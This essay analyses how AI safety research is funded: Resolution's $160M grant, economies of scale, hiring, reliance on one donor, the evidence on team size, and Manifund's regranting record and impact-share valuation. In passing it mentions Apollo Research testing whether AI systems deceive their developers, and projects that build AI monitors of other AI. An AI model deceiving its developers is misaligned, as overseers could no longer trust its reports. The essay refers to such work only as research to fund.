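Fixed costs are a stronger reason for large organisations to receive extra money. In its launch announcement, Resolution argued that AI companies may keep their most advanced models from general release for long periods and share them only with outsiders who have invested heavily in security. In some cases the company may not be free to decide alone who gets access. An organisation with many projects can protect them all with one security system, so Resolution expected to afford security that a small nonprofit could not.

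The possible saving is easy to illustrate. Suppose adequate security costs $2 million a year whatever the size of the organisation, and each researcher costs $400,000 a year. (Both figures are invented, because Resolution's announcement does not put a price on security.)

| Researchers | Total cost per year | Share spent on security | Cost per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $4M | 50% | $800,000 |
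| 20 | $10M | 20% | $500,000 |
| 60 | $26M | 8% | $433,000 |

On these figures, researchers in the group of five would have to be nearly twice as productive as those in the group of sixty to give a funder the same value. A group with a budget of $1 million could not get access at all. If its work needs the most advanced models, a funder has good reason to choose a larger organisation instead, because the economies of scale are real.

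However, the saving applies only to work that needs such access. A mathematician who can make progress with a publicly available model gains little from expensive security. Security costs also rise with size rather than staying fixed, because a larger organisation has more staff to vet, more devices to protect and probably more people trying to break in. The table therefore overstates the advantage of large organisations.

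Resolution expects its automated research to use a great many tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models. Unlike security costs, these computing costs grow roughly in proportion to the number of projects, so a large organisation does not automatically pay less per project. It may negotiate a discount, and its projects can share the engineers who build the automated research tools, but these savings apply to only part of the cost.

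High computing costs can justify a large grant even to a small organisation. A funder could in principle give five researchers $20 million to spend on computing, which would make sense if so few people could direct that much automated work. Resolution is betting that it will need both the computers and several dozen people from different fields.

Fundraising staff are another fixed cost. A fundraiser who costs $150,000 a year takes up 1.5 percent of the income of an organisation that raises $10 million, but 30 percent of the income of one that raises $500,000. The smaller organisation will probably leave the job to its director, who then has less time for research. Good security can make new research possible, but a fundraiser mostly helps one organisation win money that another might have received. Unless the fundraiser brings in new donors or helps funders choose better, the field gains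 little, so this part of the large organisation's advantage is much closer to the kind that needs correcting.

The same is true of one of Resolution's own reasons for being large. "More crassly," its founders wrote, a big organisation offers "a larger single target for funding". A donor who wants to give away $100 million can do it with one decision. Resolution was probably right that this would make fundraising easier, but that is no evidence that the research will be better. An intermediary that divides the same $100 million among small groups would be just as convenient for the donor.

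Small groups might also share the fixed costs without merging, for instance by paying for security together. Resolution hopes to share its tools for automated research with other organisations, but it does not know how this would fit with the security required for access to the most advanced models. An AI company may be willing to trust one organisation with one set of rules, but much less willing to trust a dozen groups that use the same servers. If so, large organisations will keep an advantage in this kind of work. If the company does accept a shared system, even small groups will save money by using it.

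On fixed costs alone, AI companies would be a better place for the research than Resolution, because they already have the models, the security and the computers. Resolution considered this and chose to stay independent, partly so that it could warn the public loudly if alignment turned out to be very hard, and partly because it thought safety research inside the companies had narrowed to too few approaches. A small group could object that research inside a large nonprofit is also too narrow. Resolution plans to give its research directors a good deal of autonomy for this reason, but they will still report to Irving and depend on one organisation's budget.

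### How pay attracts researchers and then grants

Large grants also help organisations offer the pay that attracts experienced researchers, and having those researchers makes the next grant easier to approve. Resolution says it pays well above what is normal at nonprofits and universities, although it will not match the shares that leading AI companies give their staff. The last third of its grant depends on hiring success, among other conditions.

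Job security matters as well as salary. FAR.AI says its new funding lets it offer "competitive, long-term positions" as it grows from 15 researchers to more than 30. A group funded by one-year grants cannot credibly promise three years of work, even if it can match the salary.

A small group that tries to compete on pay has to shrink. If it spends $600,000 a year on four researchers at $150,000 each, and a larger organisation offers each of them $250,000, it can match the offer for only two. It then has half the staff, and its next proposal looks weaker to a funder who judges it by its team.

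Whether this harms the field depends on where the new staff come from. The field gains researchers if higher pay persuades other mathematicians to leave universities, as Murfet did, or persuades people to leave AI companies' product teams. When a large nonprofit hires from a small one, the researcher only changes employer. That may still be worthwhile if the person gets more done there, for example because of better colleagues or more computing power, but the large organisation has no particular reason to consider the small one's loss.

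Resolution acknowledged at its launch that it might worsen the shortage of founders by recruiting experienced researchers who could otherwise help start new organisations. It also does not plan to take on researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, so other organisations will have to train them and may then lose them to better-paid jobs just as they become most useful. A funder that pays for a large organisation's salaries could offset some of this damage by also funding competitive salaries at small groups.

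It is hard to say how strong the loop is in practice. Resolution won its grant before it had hired most of its staff, so the loop does little to explain that award. The first real test will be whether the people Resolution hires with this money help it raise the much larger sum it hopes for next.

### Familiar people and familiar cities

Grantmakers check applicants partly by asking people they trust, and those people mostly know others who work at the same places, attend the same conferences or live in the same cities. Successful applicants then join the network and vouch for later applicants. Large organisations benefit from this even when nobody favours them, because they have more staff whom a grantmaker might know.

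If a grantmaker has a chance p of knowing any given researcher, the chance of knowing at least one member of a team of n people is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

when the chances are independent. With p at 5 percent, a grantmaker has a 14 percent chance of knowing somebody in a team of three, and a 95 percent chance with a team of sixty. Distance matters just as much. If a team works far from the field's main cities and p is only half a percent, even sixty people give it a 26 percent chance. (Colleagues tend to know the same people, so real networks are less generous to large teams than this.)

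The San Francisco Bay Area is one of those familiar places. Resolution chose Berkeley as its main base, although some of its researchers work from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. FAR.AI also runs a shared workspace in Berkeley, which it describes as a hub for AI safety. Researchers who gather in one place can meet often and help one another more, but a grantmaker who relies on the same place for references will miss people who never go there.

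One critic of AI governance funding predicted in May 2026 that the expected flood of new money would go by default to those who already had some. The critic argued that funders overlook people in cities such as Lagos, Nairobi, Jakarta and São Paulo who are drafting rules for AI and teaching the public about it, often without salaries or an institution behind them. In the critic's view, this happens because funders look for people they can verify through channels they already trust. The critic suggested that funders instead judge the quality of the work and send scouts to places where they know few people.

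The critic gave no figures on how many good applicants funders miss this way, so the size of the problem is unknown. The argument is strongest for governance, where local knowledge is part of the merit of the work. Someone who understands Nigerian law and politics can see problems with a proposed rule that a researcher in California would miss, whereas a proof about machine learning is equally good wherever its author lives, and a specialist can check it without knowing the author. References from trusted contacts save time in both cases, but a funder who never looks beyond them never tests whether relying on them works. FAR.AI's plan to hold its alignment workshops in new regions, including Asia and the Global South, might widen the network a little, though attendees would still need funding afterwards.

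Some potential applicants keep their distance from funders by choice. By one count from around 2024, more than 20 think tanks outside the United States may have avoided money from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, because they did not want to seem to be under American influence. They need donors from their own countries, or an intermediary that their governments would regard as independent, so better scouting by an American funder would not help them.

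### Dependence on one main donor

Coefficient Giving provides so much of the field's money that its judgement can shape an organisation's whole future. An assessor in SFF's 2024 grant round estimated that organisations able to get money from Coefficient's main donors often received about 80 percent of their funding from them. Those donors had recently stopped supporting several kinds of work. The assessor guessed that organisations in categories the donors did not fund could reach only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money, and that they had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others in the SFF round.

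These are one person's rough estimates, and the field has gained several funders since then. But they show how the other mechanisms can depend on a single decision. An organisation that Coefficient turns down has no large past grant to show the next funder, cannot match the salaries of organisations that Coefficient supports, and has less to spend on security. These disadvantages are appropriate if Coefficient judged the organisation correctly, but there may be no other funder with enough money to correct a mistake.

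FAR.AI has raised money from several sources, which it argues helps it stay independent and survive changes in what funders want. It still lists Coefficient first among its principal supporters. Resolution, which started with only Coefficient's money, hopes to raise its next, larger round from several sources.

Very large organisations will find it hard to avoid depending on a single funder. Among the other funders in Manifund's bulletin, only the OpenAI Foundation and Longview Philanthropy expect to give more than $160 million to AI safety in 2026. A small group that needs $200,000 has, in principle, many more places to ask. But size may also protect a large organisation. If Coefficient refused to renew its support, a team of several dozen researchers that it had spent more than $100 million building might break up. That is a fair reason to keep paying if the team would be hard to assemble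 again, but not if the research has stopped producing results. The more a funder has already spent, the harder it may find it to admit that the results have stopped.

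## Whether alignment research gains from concentrated funding

A funder with $160 million for alignment research could give it to one organisation of sixty people or to a dozen smaller groups. The large organisation may find it easier to win the money, but concentrating the funding helps the research only if people get more done in one organisation than in several smaller groups.

### The case for one large organisation

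Resolution argues that alignment research gains from concentrated funding, mainly because one line of research can fill the gaps in another. Timaeus specialised in singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks change as they train. The founders expect the theory to show when an intervention during training would have the most effect, but not what the intervention should aim for. Irving has worked on scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. That research could supply the aim, but only if somebody knows which habits a model is likely to learn.

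Debate, a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue before a judge, is another example. Game theorists may prove that honesty is the best strategy for both systems, but the proof is no use if training never leads the systems to that strategy. Learning theorists are the ones who might find out whether it does.

How often researchers talk matters because the founders think superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, may be only a few years away. Over three years, separate organisations that share ideas every six months would do so six times, while colleagues who talk every week would do so about 150 times. But the six-month interval is the founders' own illustration, and separate groups that publish quickly and visit each other could exchange ideas much more often. The founders' main evidence is their experience of working together while Timaeus and the UK team were still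 separate. That experience suggests that the ideas fit together, but also that researchers can discover this without sharing an employer.

Automated research also needs engineers to write the instructions and tools that AI models work with, arrange for one company's model to check another's, and build tests that catch errors. A large organisation can use this work in all its projects, whereas a group of five theorists would have to build its own version or do without. Small groups also can't spread security costs over many projects. Resolution's computing budget will pay for tokens and small and medium-sized experiments, but not large training runs, according to its *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

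Experienced leaders are scarce too. If only twenty people could lead this kind of research (an invented number) and they were split evenly among ten organisations, all twenty would probably lose time to fundraising and hiring. A single organisation employing all of them could leave most of that work to specialist staff.

Researchers who study science funding often call the smallest workable group a critical mass. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* includes the argument that small groups often lack the critical mass for exchanges between scientists to transform their work. But the threshold may be low. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* reviews earlier studies, puts it at around five to eight people, and finds no conclusive evidence of economies of scale. A study of Norwegian microbiologists found no correlation between group size and productivity,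 and a later analysis of British research units found no link between size and either productivity or citations. Critical mass is therefore a good argument against funding isolated individuals, but it gives little reason to prefer a group of sixty researchers to a group of eight.

### Autonomy within one organisation

Resolution's founders want to keep what they think makes small teams succeed, including a clear focus, opinionated leaders and little time spent on coordination. They plan a federated structure in which a handful of research directors, all reporting to Irving, each choose their own research, hire their staff and shape their team's culture. Possible divisions include scalable oversight, learning theory and game theory, but the final list depends on who joins.

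With five directors and the planned 40 to 80 staff, each division would have at most 8 to 16 people, above the critical mass found in the studies of research groups. The structure also keeps coordination manageable. Sixty people who all need to keep in touch form 1,770 pairs, whereas five teams of twelve form 330 pairs within teams, plus ten between the directors.

But most of the 1,430 pairs that disappear are links between research areas, which were the main reason for putting everyone in one organisation. Divisions that keep to themselves are much like separate nonprofits that share an office, while those that work closely together have to spend more time on coordination and their ideas may become more alike. The founders worry that their own research could narrow in this way, as they think it has at AI companies.

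Directors who work for the same organisation also depend on some of the same decisions. One researcher wrote in 2026 that Resolution had withdrawn his job offer because his public political statements might put off other recruits. He feared that Resolution would become the main centre for theoretical alignment research without being open to unusual thinking. Some commenters thought its worry about recruitment was reasonable. Even if it was, a refusal from a single organisation closes all its divisions to an applicant. If the divisions were separate organisations, the applicant could try another one with different priorities.

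Legal trouble can spread in the same way. A supporter of centralisation acknowledged in the discussion *More centralisation* that a serious mistake at one large organisation can bring down many projects at once. Large organisations therefore tend to avoid risks, while small ones can act faster. A federated structure lets a division's director act somewhat faster, but does not protect the division from a lawsuit against the whole organisation.

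### The argument for more organisations

In 2023 the founder of a new AI safety group argued that the field needed many more organisations. He guessed that there were two to twenty times as many people able to do useful work as places for them, and that existing organisations would not grow fast enough to hire them. He admitted that he had no solid method for the estimate and that he was biased because he had just started an organisation.

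He thought little would be lost if a new group failed, because many of the people it hired would otherwise not have worked on safety at all and could take what they had learned elsewhere. He also favoured backing more people because he thought it was hard to predict who would do the best work. He suggested a starter package of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for groups of up to five, to last about a year. He found Hoogland's work on singular learning theory so promising that he would have given it more than $500,000, over three times what Timaeus's first regrantors gave.

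The field has grown since then, though more slowly than he wanted. He assumed that 100 to 500 people worked full time on alignment and hoped for tenfold growth every two years, which would have meant at least 3,000 by 2026. Abramovitch's estimate for 2026 was 1,400 for AI safety as a whole. The supply of good organisations has grown too. Zvi (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, recalls that he struggled to find worthy applicants as an SFF assessor in 2021. He found plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025, many of them outgrowing what SFF could give.

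New organisations have also brought different approaches. RESI, a research institute whose founders include cryptographers, wants to define safety properties precisely before anyone builds a system, much as cryptographers define what it means for a code to be secure. Sampura Research, a nonprofit that two former Google employees are setting up, is designing a "judge" that combines AI with human reviewers. It had raised $6.5 million, with another $4.2 million pledged, according to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*. LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, is building an AI system to monitor other AI systems. It will spend part of its C$300 million in government backing on its own computing infrastructure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. LawZero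 is evidence for both sides because it adds an independent approach but needs a great deal of money to pursue it.

The 2023 argument applies less well to experienced researchers today. Its author saw a surplus of capable people, but Resolution's founders see a shortage of people experienced enough to help start an organisation. Both can be right if the surplus is mostly junior researchers. A large grant to Resolution does little to help junior researchers directly.

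In a 2023 comment on Manifund's announcement of its regranting programme, a former grantmaker was much keener on "sizeable organizations" than on tiny ones, and hoped that regrantors would fund projects within the larger ones. Chen replied that the field could learn from technology startups. The commenter answered that startups are worth backing because a few grow enormously, so the startup model also depends on large organisations.

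That exchange leaves room for a funder to start many small groups and then expand the best. MATS, now a well-known training programme for alignment researchers, was some students' side project when it received $250,000 in 2019. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) says that many of the funder's most important grantees did not look important at first. The letter selects successes, so it does not show how many similar grants failed. Still, if funders cannot recognise the best groups early, they have a good reason to start more groups.

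### Five independent bets

Resolution's founders say they know of no approach to alignment that is highly likely to succeed by itself. They hope that at least one of several will work, and a simple calculation shows why that favours variety. Suppose that each approach has a 10 percent chance of success and that the outcomes are independent. The chance that at least one of n approaches succeeds is

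1 − 0.9ⁿ

which comes to 41 percent for five approaches. Returns diminish, because each new approach matters only if all the others fail. The first adds 10 percentage points, the second adds 9 and the fifth adds 6.6. But a funder who puts all the money into one approach does better only if five times the money raises its chance of success from 10 percent to more than 41 percent.

Resolution also plans to pursue several approaches, so the closer comparison is between five separate groups and five divisions of one organisation. The divisions may be more likely to fail together. They might share a mistaken assumption, or use the same automated research tools and miss the same error. Suppose that with probability c all five divisions succeed or fail together, and otherwise their outcomes are independent. (In this model c is also the correlation between any two of them.) If sharing ideas raises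 each division's chance of success to q, the chance of at least one success is

cq + (1 − c)(1 − (1 − q)⁵)

The table gives the result for several values.

| Correlation between divisions | Each has a 10% chance | Each has a 15% chance | Each has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 56% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 45% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 35% | 44% |
| 0.75 | 18% | 25% | 32% |

If the correlation between its divisions' results is 0.25, the large organisation matches five independent groups when sharing ideas raises each division's chance of success from 10 to about 13 percent. At a correlation of 0.5, sharing has to raise that chance to about 18 percent, and at 0.75 even doubling it is not enough. The case for concentration therefore depends on how much researchers learn from one another without starting to make the same mistakes.

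Separate groups aren't fully independent either. They read the same papers, use the same commercial AI models and often depend on Coefficient Giving for money. If their correlation is 0.25, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 33 percent. A large organisation with a correlation of 0.5 then needs only about a 14 percent chance of success per division to match them. A funder who wants the benefits of dispersal should therefore look for groups that disagree about the problem, since five groups with the same plan would add little.

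The model also leaves out one of Resolution's best arguments, that partial successes can add up. If two teams each have a 30 percent chance of finding half of a solution, there is a 9 percent chance that both halves are found, but someone still has to notice that they fit together. Colleagues are more likely to notice than strangers, although published papers give strangers a chance too. Resolution similarly argues that a team that finds a flaw in a shared research tool can fix it for everyone.

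### What larger grants buy

The evidence from other sciences mostly favours spreading money. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, examined 374 Canadian university researchers in three fields who won grants from the national science council in 2002. They compared the size of each researcher's grants over four years with their published papers and how often other scientists cited those papers.

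They assumed that impact I depends on funding F according to

I = aFᵇ

where a and b are constants estimated from the data. If b is 1, doubling a grant doubles the output. If b is less than 1, two researchers with half the money each produce more in total than one researcher with all of it. Their estimates of b were:

| Measure of impact | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
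| Papers published | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Total citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations of the best paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

With b at 0.40, doubling a grant produces only 32 percent more papers. Diminishing returns are clearest for highly cited papers, where all three estimates are well below 1. For total citations the data cannot rule out that output simply rises in proportion to money. In the example of the five approaches, putting all the money into one of them would pay only if b were above about 0.88, and eleven of the twelve estimates are lower than that. (The comparison is loose, because a count of papers is not a chance of success.)

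Fortin and Currie also asked whether large grants lead to the biggest discoveries. The best paper by a researcher with twice the average grant attracted 58 percent more citations than the best paper by a researcher with an average grant, but 14 percent fewer than the better of two such researchers' best papers. The two smaller grants together also produced 20 percent more high-impact papers than the single large one. Researchers whose grants later increased did not become more productive on average.

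These results do not carry over neatly to a nonprofit. The Canadian grants covered expenses such as supplies, fieldwork and students' wages, while universities generally already paid the professors' salaries, so the council got a second professor's time almost free when it divided its money between two. A philanthropist who funds a second alignment group has to pay everyone's salary, so spreading the money costs more. The grants were also small, and funding explained at most 28 percent of the differences between researchers. Fortin and Currie did not deny the value of very large projects such as the Human Genome Project.

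### Do small teams make the bigger breakthroughs?

A better-known argument for small groups comes from Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans, who reported in *Nature* in 2019 that small teams disrupt science while large teams develop existing ideas. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. Their measure, the disruption index, depends on how later papers cite a given paper and the work it built on:

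D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite only the paper, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite only the references. A paper scores near 1 if later researchers cite it but not its references, and near −1 if they nearly always cite it together with them. Papers with more authors had lower scores on average.

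Alexander Petersen and colleagues challenged this result in 2024. When they adjusted for the length of the reference list and the number of citations, larger teams had a slight advantage. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that this analysis had counted only the citations from the first five years. They reproduced its result over that period, but found that small teams regained their advantage with at least ten years of citations. They argued that the work of small teams takes longer to gain recognition.

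The latest study, *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026), analysed 47 million papers and attributed the earlier finding that small teams are more disruptive to long reference lists, which are more common in papers by large teams. Suppose a later paper that cites yours has a 5 percent chance of also citing any one of your references. If you list five references, the chance that it cites none of them is 77 percent. If you list thirty, the chance is only 21 percent, so your paper looks less disruptive even though its ideas are the same.

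To remove the effect of reference-list length, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from multi-author papers until their lists were as short as those of single-author papers. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted citations over two years, over thirty years or with no time limit. That weakens the defence by Lin and colleagues, because slow recognition cannot explain a result that also holds over thirty years. Lin and colleagues had also adjusted for reference length, but they used a smooth curve, whereas the index falls steeply up to about thirty references and then levels off.

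Huang and Xie then proposed a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. The index rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. Across six lists of recognised breakthroughs, including Nobel Prize-winning papers, it ranked a recognised paper above an ordinary one 94 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the list, compared with 26 to 79 percent for the old index.

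The new index may partly measure popularity, however. Suppose two papers each build on a reference with 200 later citations, and a tenth of the researchers who cite each paper also cite its reference. If the first paper has 1,000 citations and the second has 10, the first scores 0.73 and the second 0.04. Prize-winning papers and papers by large teams both tend to have many citations, which could account for some of the new index's success. Huang and Xie do not claim that adding authors makes a paper more disruptive, since large teams may also have better resources or choose different topics.

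A funder should therefore no longer rely on the 2019 finding as a reason to prefer small organisations. The reversed finding is not a good reason to prefer large ones either. Both studies count the authors on a paper, which can differ from the size of an organisation, since an organisation of sixty people can publish papers by teams of three, and researchers at five small nonprofits can write a paper together. The studies' largest categories are also small compared with Resolution.

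### What alignment research has in common with other sciences

Scientists in other fields usually have decades to build on each other's papers. If alignment researchers have only a few years, exchanging findings quickly matters more, and it may be worth paying more for an organisation that gets results slightly sooner. But a short deadline also makes it harder to recover if one large organisation spends two years on a mistaken approach.

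How much alignment research gains from concentrated funding depends mostly on how much computing it needs. A mathematician who needs only paper, a salary and an ordinary AI subscription can work almost anywhere, so the Canadian results are a reasonable guide for that kind of work. An automated laboratory that runs thousands of experiments is more like a telescope or a particle accelerator, which has to be funded as a whole, although a funder can divide a computing budget much more easily than a telescope. The parts that can't be divided are mainly security and engineering, and small groups might be able to share some of those through formal ties between organisations.

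The supply of capable founders limits how widely funders can spread their money. Resolution's grant could give about 24 organisations as much money each as Sampura has raised so far, but only if funders could find 24 capable founding teams. As long as founders are as scarce as Coefficient reports, some large grants will go to existing leaders because nobody else is ready to use the money. Funders can still set aside part of the money for groups of five to eight people and give more to those that do well.

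## Regranting through individual experts

Regranting lets a funder support many small groups without assessing each of them. Manifund has run a regranting programme for AI safety every year since 2023. Most of its regrantors are researchers or heads of organisations, who choose grants alongside their main jobs.

### The FTX Future Fund

Manifund took the idea from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 2022 the fund gave budgets to individual regrantors and paid them for the work. It distributed about $100 million in six months, according to Manifund, although that total may include grants that the fund's own staff chose. In a review that year, the fund considered regranting a very promising way to find new people and projects.

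The scheme ended when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The bankrupt company has since tried to recover money from recipients, and *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* (Piancey, 2026) describes one such claim. In March 2022 Manifold Markets, Chen's prediction-market company, applied to the fund for $500,000 to set up the charity that is now Manifund. FTX sued the company in 2024, added the charity to the suit in July 2025 and now demands at least $1,508,000. The case was still open in September 2026.

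The collapse is little evidence of whether the regrantors chose well, because FTX failed for other reasons. But it shows that a regrant is only as secure as the original donor's money. A researcher who accepts $50,000 from a regrantor can rarely check where the money came from.

### From donor to recipient

Manifund's first round began in 2023 with $1.5 million from an anonymous donor and some smaller gifts. Its 14 regrantors had budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 each. Donors can support the whole pool, raise the budgets of regrantors they trust or nominate new ones. Manifund asks large donors to add 5 percent to their donations for its running costs.

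A regrantor usually finds a project through personal contacts, talks to the people behind it and decides how much to offer. Researchers can also post proposals on Manifund's website, where any regrantor may fund them. The regrantor then publishes the amount and the reasons for the grant. Manifund checks that the project is genuine, legal and within its charitable aims, but leaves the regrantor to judge the research. If the need is urgent, the recipient can have the money within a week of the recommendation.

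Manifund's first regrantors were volunteers, unlike the Future Fund's. Chen suspected that the Future Fund's payments had created bad incentives, and he was unsure whether to pay people by the grant, by the hour or by commission.

Many recipients, such as independent researchers, people changing careers and students travelling to a conference, are not charities. Most donor-advised funds, which are accounts from which donors recommend gifts, pay only established charities. Manifund therefore handles the fiscal sponsorship, gets the grant agreement signed and transfers the money. It can also lend to companies or invest in them. Jueyan Zhang of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund arranged a $400,000 loan to the research group Ink & Switch this way. Repayments normally go back to the regrantor's account for further grants.

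Manifund advises its regrantors to keep their grants "local, small & fast". A local grant draws on something the regrantor knows and the big funders don't. To keep grants small, Manifund suggests preferring organisations that have raised less than $1 million, because larger ones probably already have a public record and fundraising staff. For example, it would rather Evan Hubinger fund the researchers he mentors at MATS than MATS itself. The advice isn't binding, and some of the largest regrants have gone against it.

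In 2026 Manifund also began inviting people who have at least $50,000 to donate to fund their own regranting budgets. Manifund says many of its best regrantors have worked at AI companies and had good judgement but little ready cash. It now wants such people to pay for part of what they distribute. If they pay for all of it, they are making ordinary donations with Manifund handling the paperwork, because nobody has delegated the choice to them. The scheme may bring in more money once Anthropic's staff can sell more of their shares.

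Budgets that come from AI company shares would also shrink if those shares fell. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. He suspects that funders such as Tallinn and Moskovitz depend heavily on AI investments too. If he is right, such a fall would leave regrantors who fund themselves short of money at the same time as the large funders.

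### What delegation saves

A funder whose staff grant $7,900 per hour of work has little reason to spend 40 hours on a grant below about $317,000. If it instead spends 100 hours setting up a $5 million regranting pool, it grants $50,000 per hour, more than six times its usual rate. Assessing the same $5 million as a hundred grants of $50,000, at 40 hours each, would take its own staff 4,000 hours, more than two years of one person's work.

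A funder might delegate even if it thinks its own staff judge better, because the pool's grants don't have to be as good as the funder's own. In the 100 hours the pool takes, staff would otherwise have granted about $790,000, which is 16 percent of the pool's $5 million. The pool is therefore worth setting up if each of its dollars adds more than 16 percent as much value as a dollar in an ordinary grant, with both measured against the next-best use of the money.

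However, this counts only the funder's hours. Manifund suggests that regrantors work at least five hours a month. Its $5 million plan for 2026 has 35 regrantors, 15 with budgets of $200,000 and 20 with $50,000. The remaining $1 million is presumably for budget increases. At five hours a month, the regrantors would together spend 2,100 hours a year. If these hours count too, and the money lasts a year, Manifund's programme would grant only about $2,300 per hour of work, less than a third of Coefficient's average.

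Delegation therefore moves work from a few grantmakers to many people with other jobs, some of them leading researchers whose time is also valuable. It saves expert time overall only when the regrantor already knows what a grantmaker would have to find out. For example, Hubinger had mentored Jesse Hoogland at MATS before he funded Timaeus, so he didn't need to ask anyone whether Hoogland was a good researcher.

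The 2025 round suggests that such savings are common. At five hours a month, its 13 regrantors would have spent 975 hours over 15 months and made 146 grants, or just under seven hours per grant. (The five hours are Manifund's recommendation, and nobody has published how long the regrantors really spent.)

Manifund also argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. This is plausible if most experts know one or two excellent projects that nobody has funded. By the same reasoning, an expert's second or third $100,000 will do less good, so a pool should add regrantors before it gives a few of them very large budgets. Manifund can start newcomers on small budgets and give more to those who choose well, much as Peter Slattery suggested for Coefficient's recruits.

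### The record so far

By mid-2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The mean grant was about $15,400. In the round from April 2025 to June 2026, half the grants were for about $6,500 or less.

Most of the money went into larger grants, though, and ten grants of $50,000 or more made up 42 percent of the $2 million in the same round. Three of the first ten regrantors that Manifund announced for 2025 do not appear in the list of grants. They may have stepped down or lacked the time. In 2023, a reader had warned that regrantors might not spend their budgets, and Chen replied that grants were already coming more slowly than he had expected.

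The table shows some of the grants that Manifund has discussed most.

| Recipient | Regrants | Funding it already had | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000 in 2023 | None for research | Merged into Resolution |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500 in 2023 | None | DeepMind and Anthropic use its tools |
| Rob Long | $7,200 in 2023 | – | Founded Eleos AI, which has raised over $2M |
| ChinaTalk | about $37,000 in 2023–24 | No outside grants | Grew to five full-time staff |
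| Apollo Research | $335,000 in 2023 | $2M | Grew to about 40 staff |
| Epoch AI | $200,000 | Grants from Coefficient and SFF | Pilot was confidential |

Neuronpedia is perhaps the best example of a project that a large funder would have missed. It began as an idea for a game, and Chen and Marcus Abramovitch were its first funders. At $7,900 an hour, a $2,500 grant justifies about 19 minutes of a grantmaker's time. Neuronpedia later became a set of tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and received funding from several larger funders.

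The two regrantors separately gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher who went on to work with Neuronpedia. The money funded six months of research, during which he released a widely used software library. He now leads work on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. Neuronpedia dropped its original idea, which suggests that the regrantors were right to bet on the people.

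Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems deceive their developers, is weaker evidence. It had already raised $2 million from Coefficient and SFF when Hubinger, Abramovitch and Tristan Hume supported it, which put it above the $1 million threshold that Manifund now recommends. Their $335,000 was about a seventh of its early funding. Apollo would almost certainly have existed without it, though it might have grown more slowly. Manifund calls this grant less exciting than the others for the same reason.

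Soon after joining Manifund, Richardson reviewed past grants in *What makes a good "regrant"?* and judged that the $200,000 for Epoch AI fitted the programme badly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had helped run the Future Fund, gave the money to pilot a new test of AI systems. The details were confidential, so other funders learned little from the grant. Epoch also had large funders already, and Richardson worried that AI companies could use such tests to make their systems more capable. Chen added that Manifund was not saying that this grant or the others in that part of the review were bad. He thought other funders could have made them just as well.

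### Did one grant repay the whole programme?

In *When you donate can matter more than where*, Manifund argues that the Timaeus grant alone justified everything it had spent on regranting. It treats donors as buying shares in a charity's impact, as investors do in a startup. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20 percent of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, which is 53 times what Timaeus raised. The regrantors' $143,000 would then be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million regranting budget to date.

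*Impact markets made concrete* sets out how Manifund thinks such shares could work. A charity starts with a million shares and sells 250,000 new ones to its donors each year. The price of a share is therefore the year's donations divided by 250,000. For Timaeus that gives $2.40 in 2023 and $128 in 2026. In general, if a charity raises M₀ in its first year and Mₜ in year t, the value of a first-year donation has grown by a factor of

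(Mₜ / 250,000) / (M₀ / 250,000) = Mₜ / M₀

The number of shares cancels, so the "return" is the money raised in the later year divided by the money raised in the first year. The $3.5 million that Coefficient gave Timaeus in 2025 does not affect it, and Timaeus's discoveries affect it only where they persuaded Coefficient to give more.

The answer also depends heavily on how much credit Timaeus deserves for Resolution's grant. Manifund notes that about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, but it chose a cautious 20 percent because Geoffrey Irving may deserve much of the credit. Coefficient has also made $52 million of the grant depend on hiring and computing needs.

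| Credited to Timaeus | Growth since 2023 | Value of the regrantors' share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of $160M | 133-fold | $19.1M |
| 20% of $160M | 53-fold | $7.6M |
| 20% of the $108M base | 36-fold | $5.2M |
| 5% of $160M | 13-fold | $1.9M |

If only the base grant counts, the regrantors' share is worth about as much as the whole regranting budget. At 5 percent, it is worth well under half that budget.

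A more basic problem is that Coefficient's grant pays Resolution's future costs, whereas investors pay for a share of future profits, so the grant is not a valuation. If computing became more expensive and Coefficient increased the grant to cover it, the regrantors' share would rise in value even though the research stayed the same. One reader of *Impact markets made concrete* objected that the model measures how well a donor predicted what other donors would do. The reader pointed out that a company's share price eventually depends on what customers pay, but a charity has no such check.

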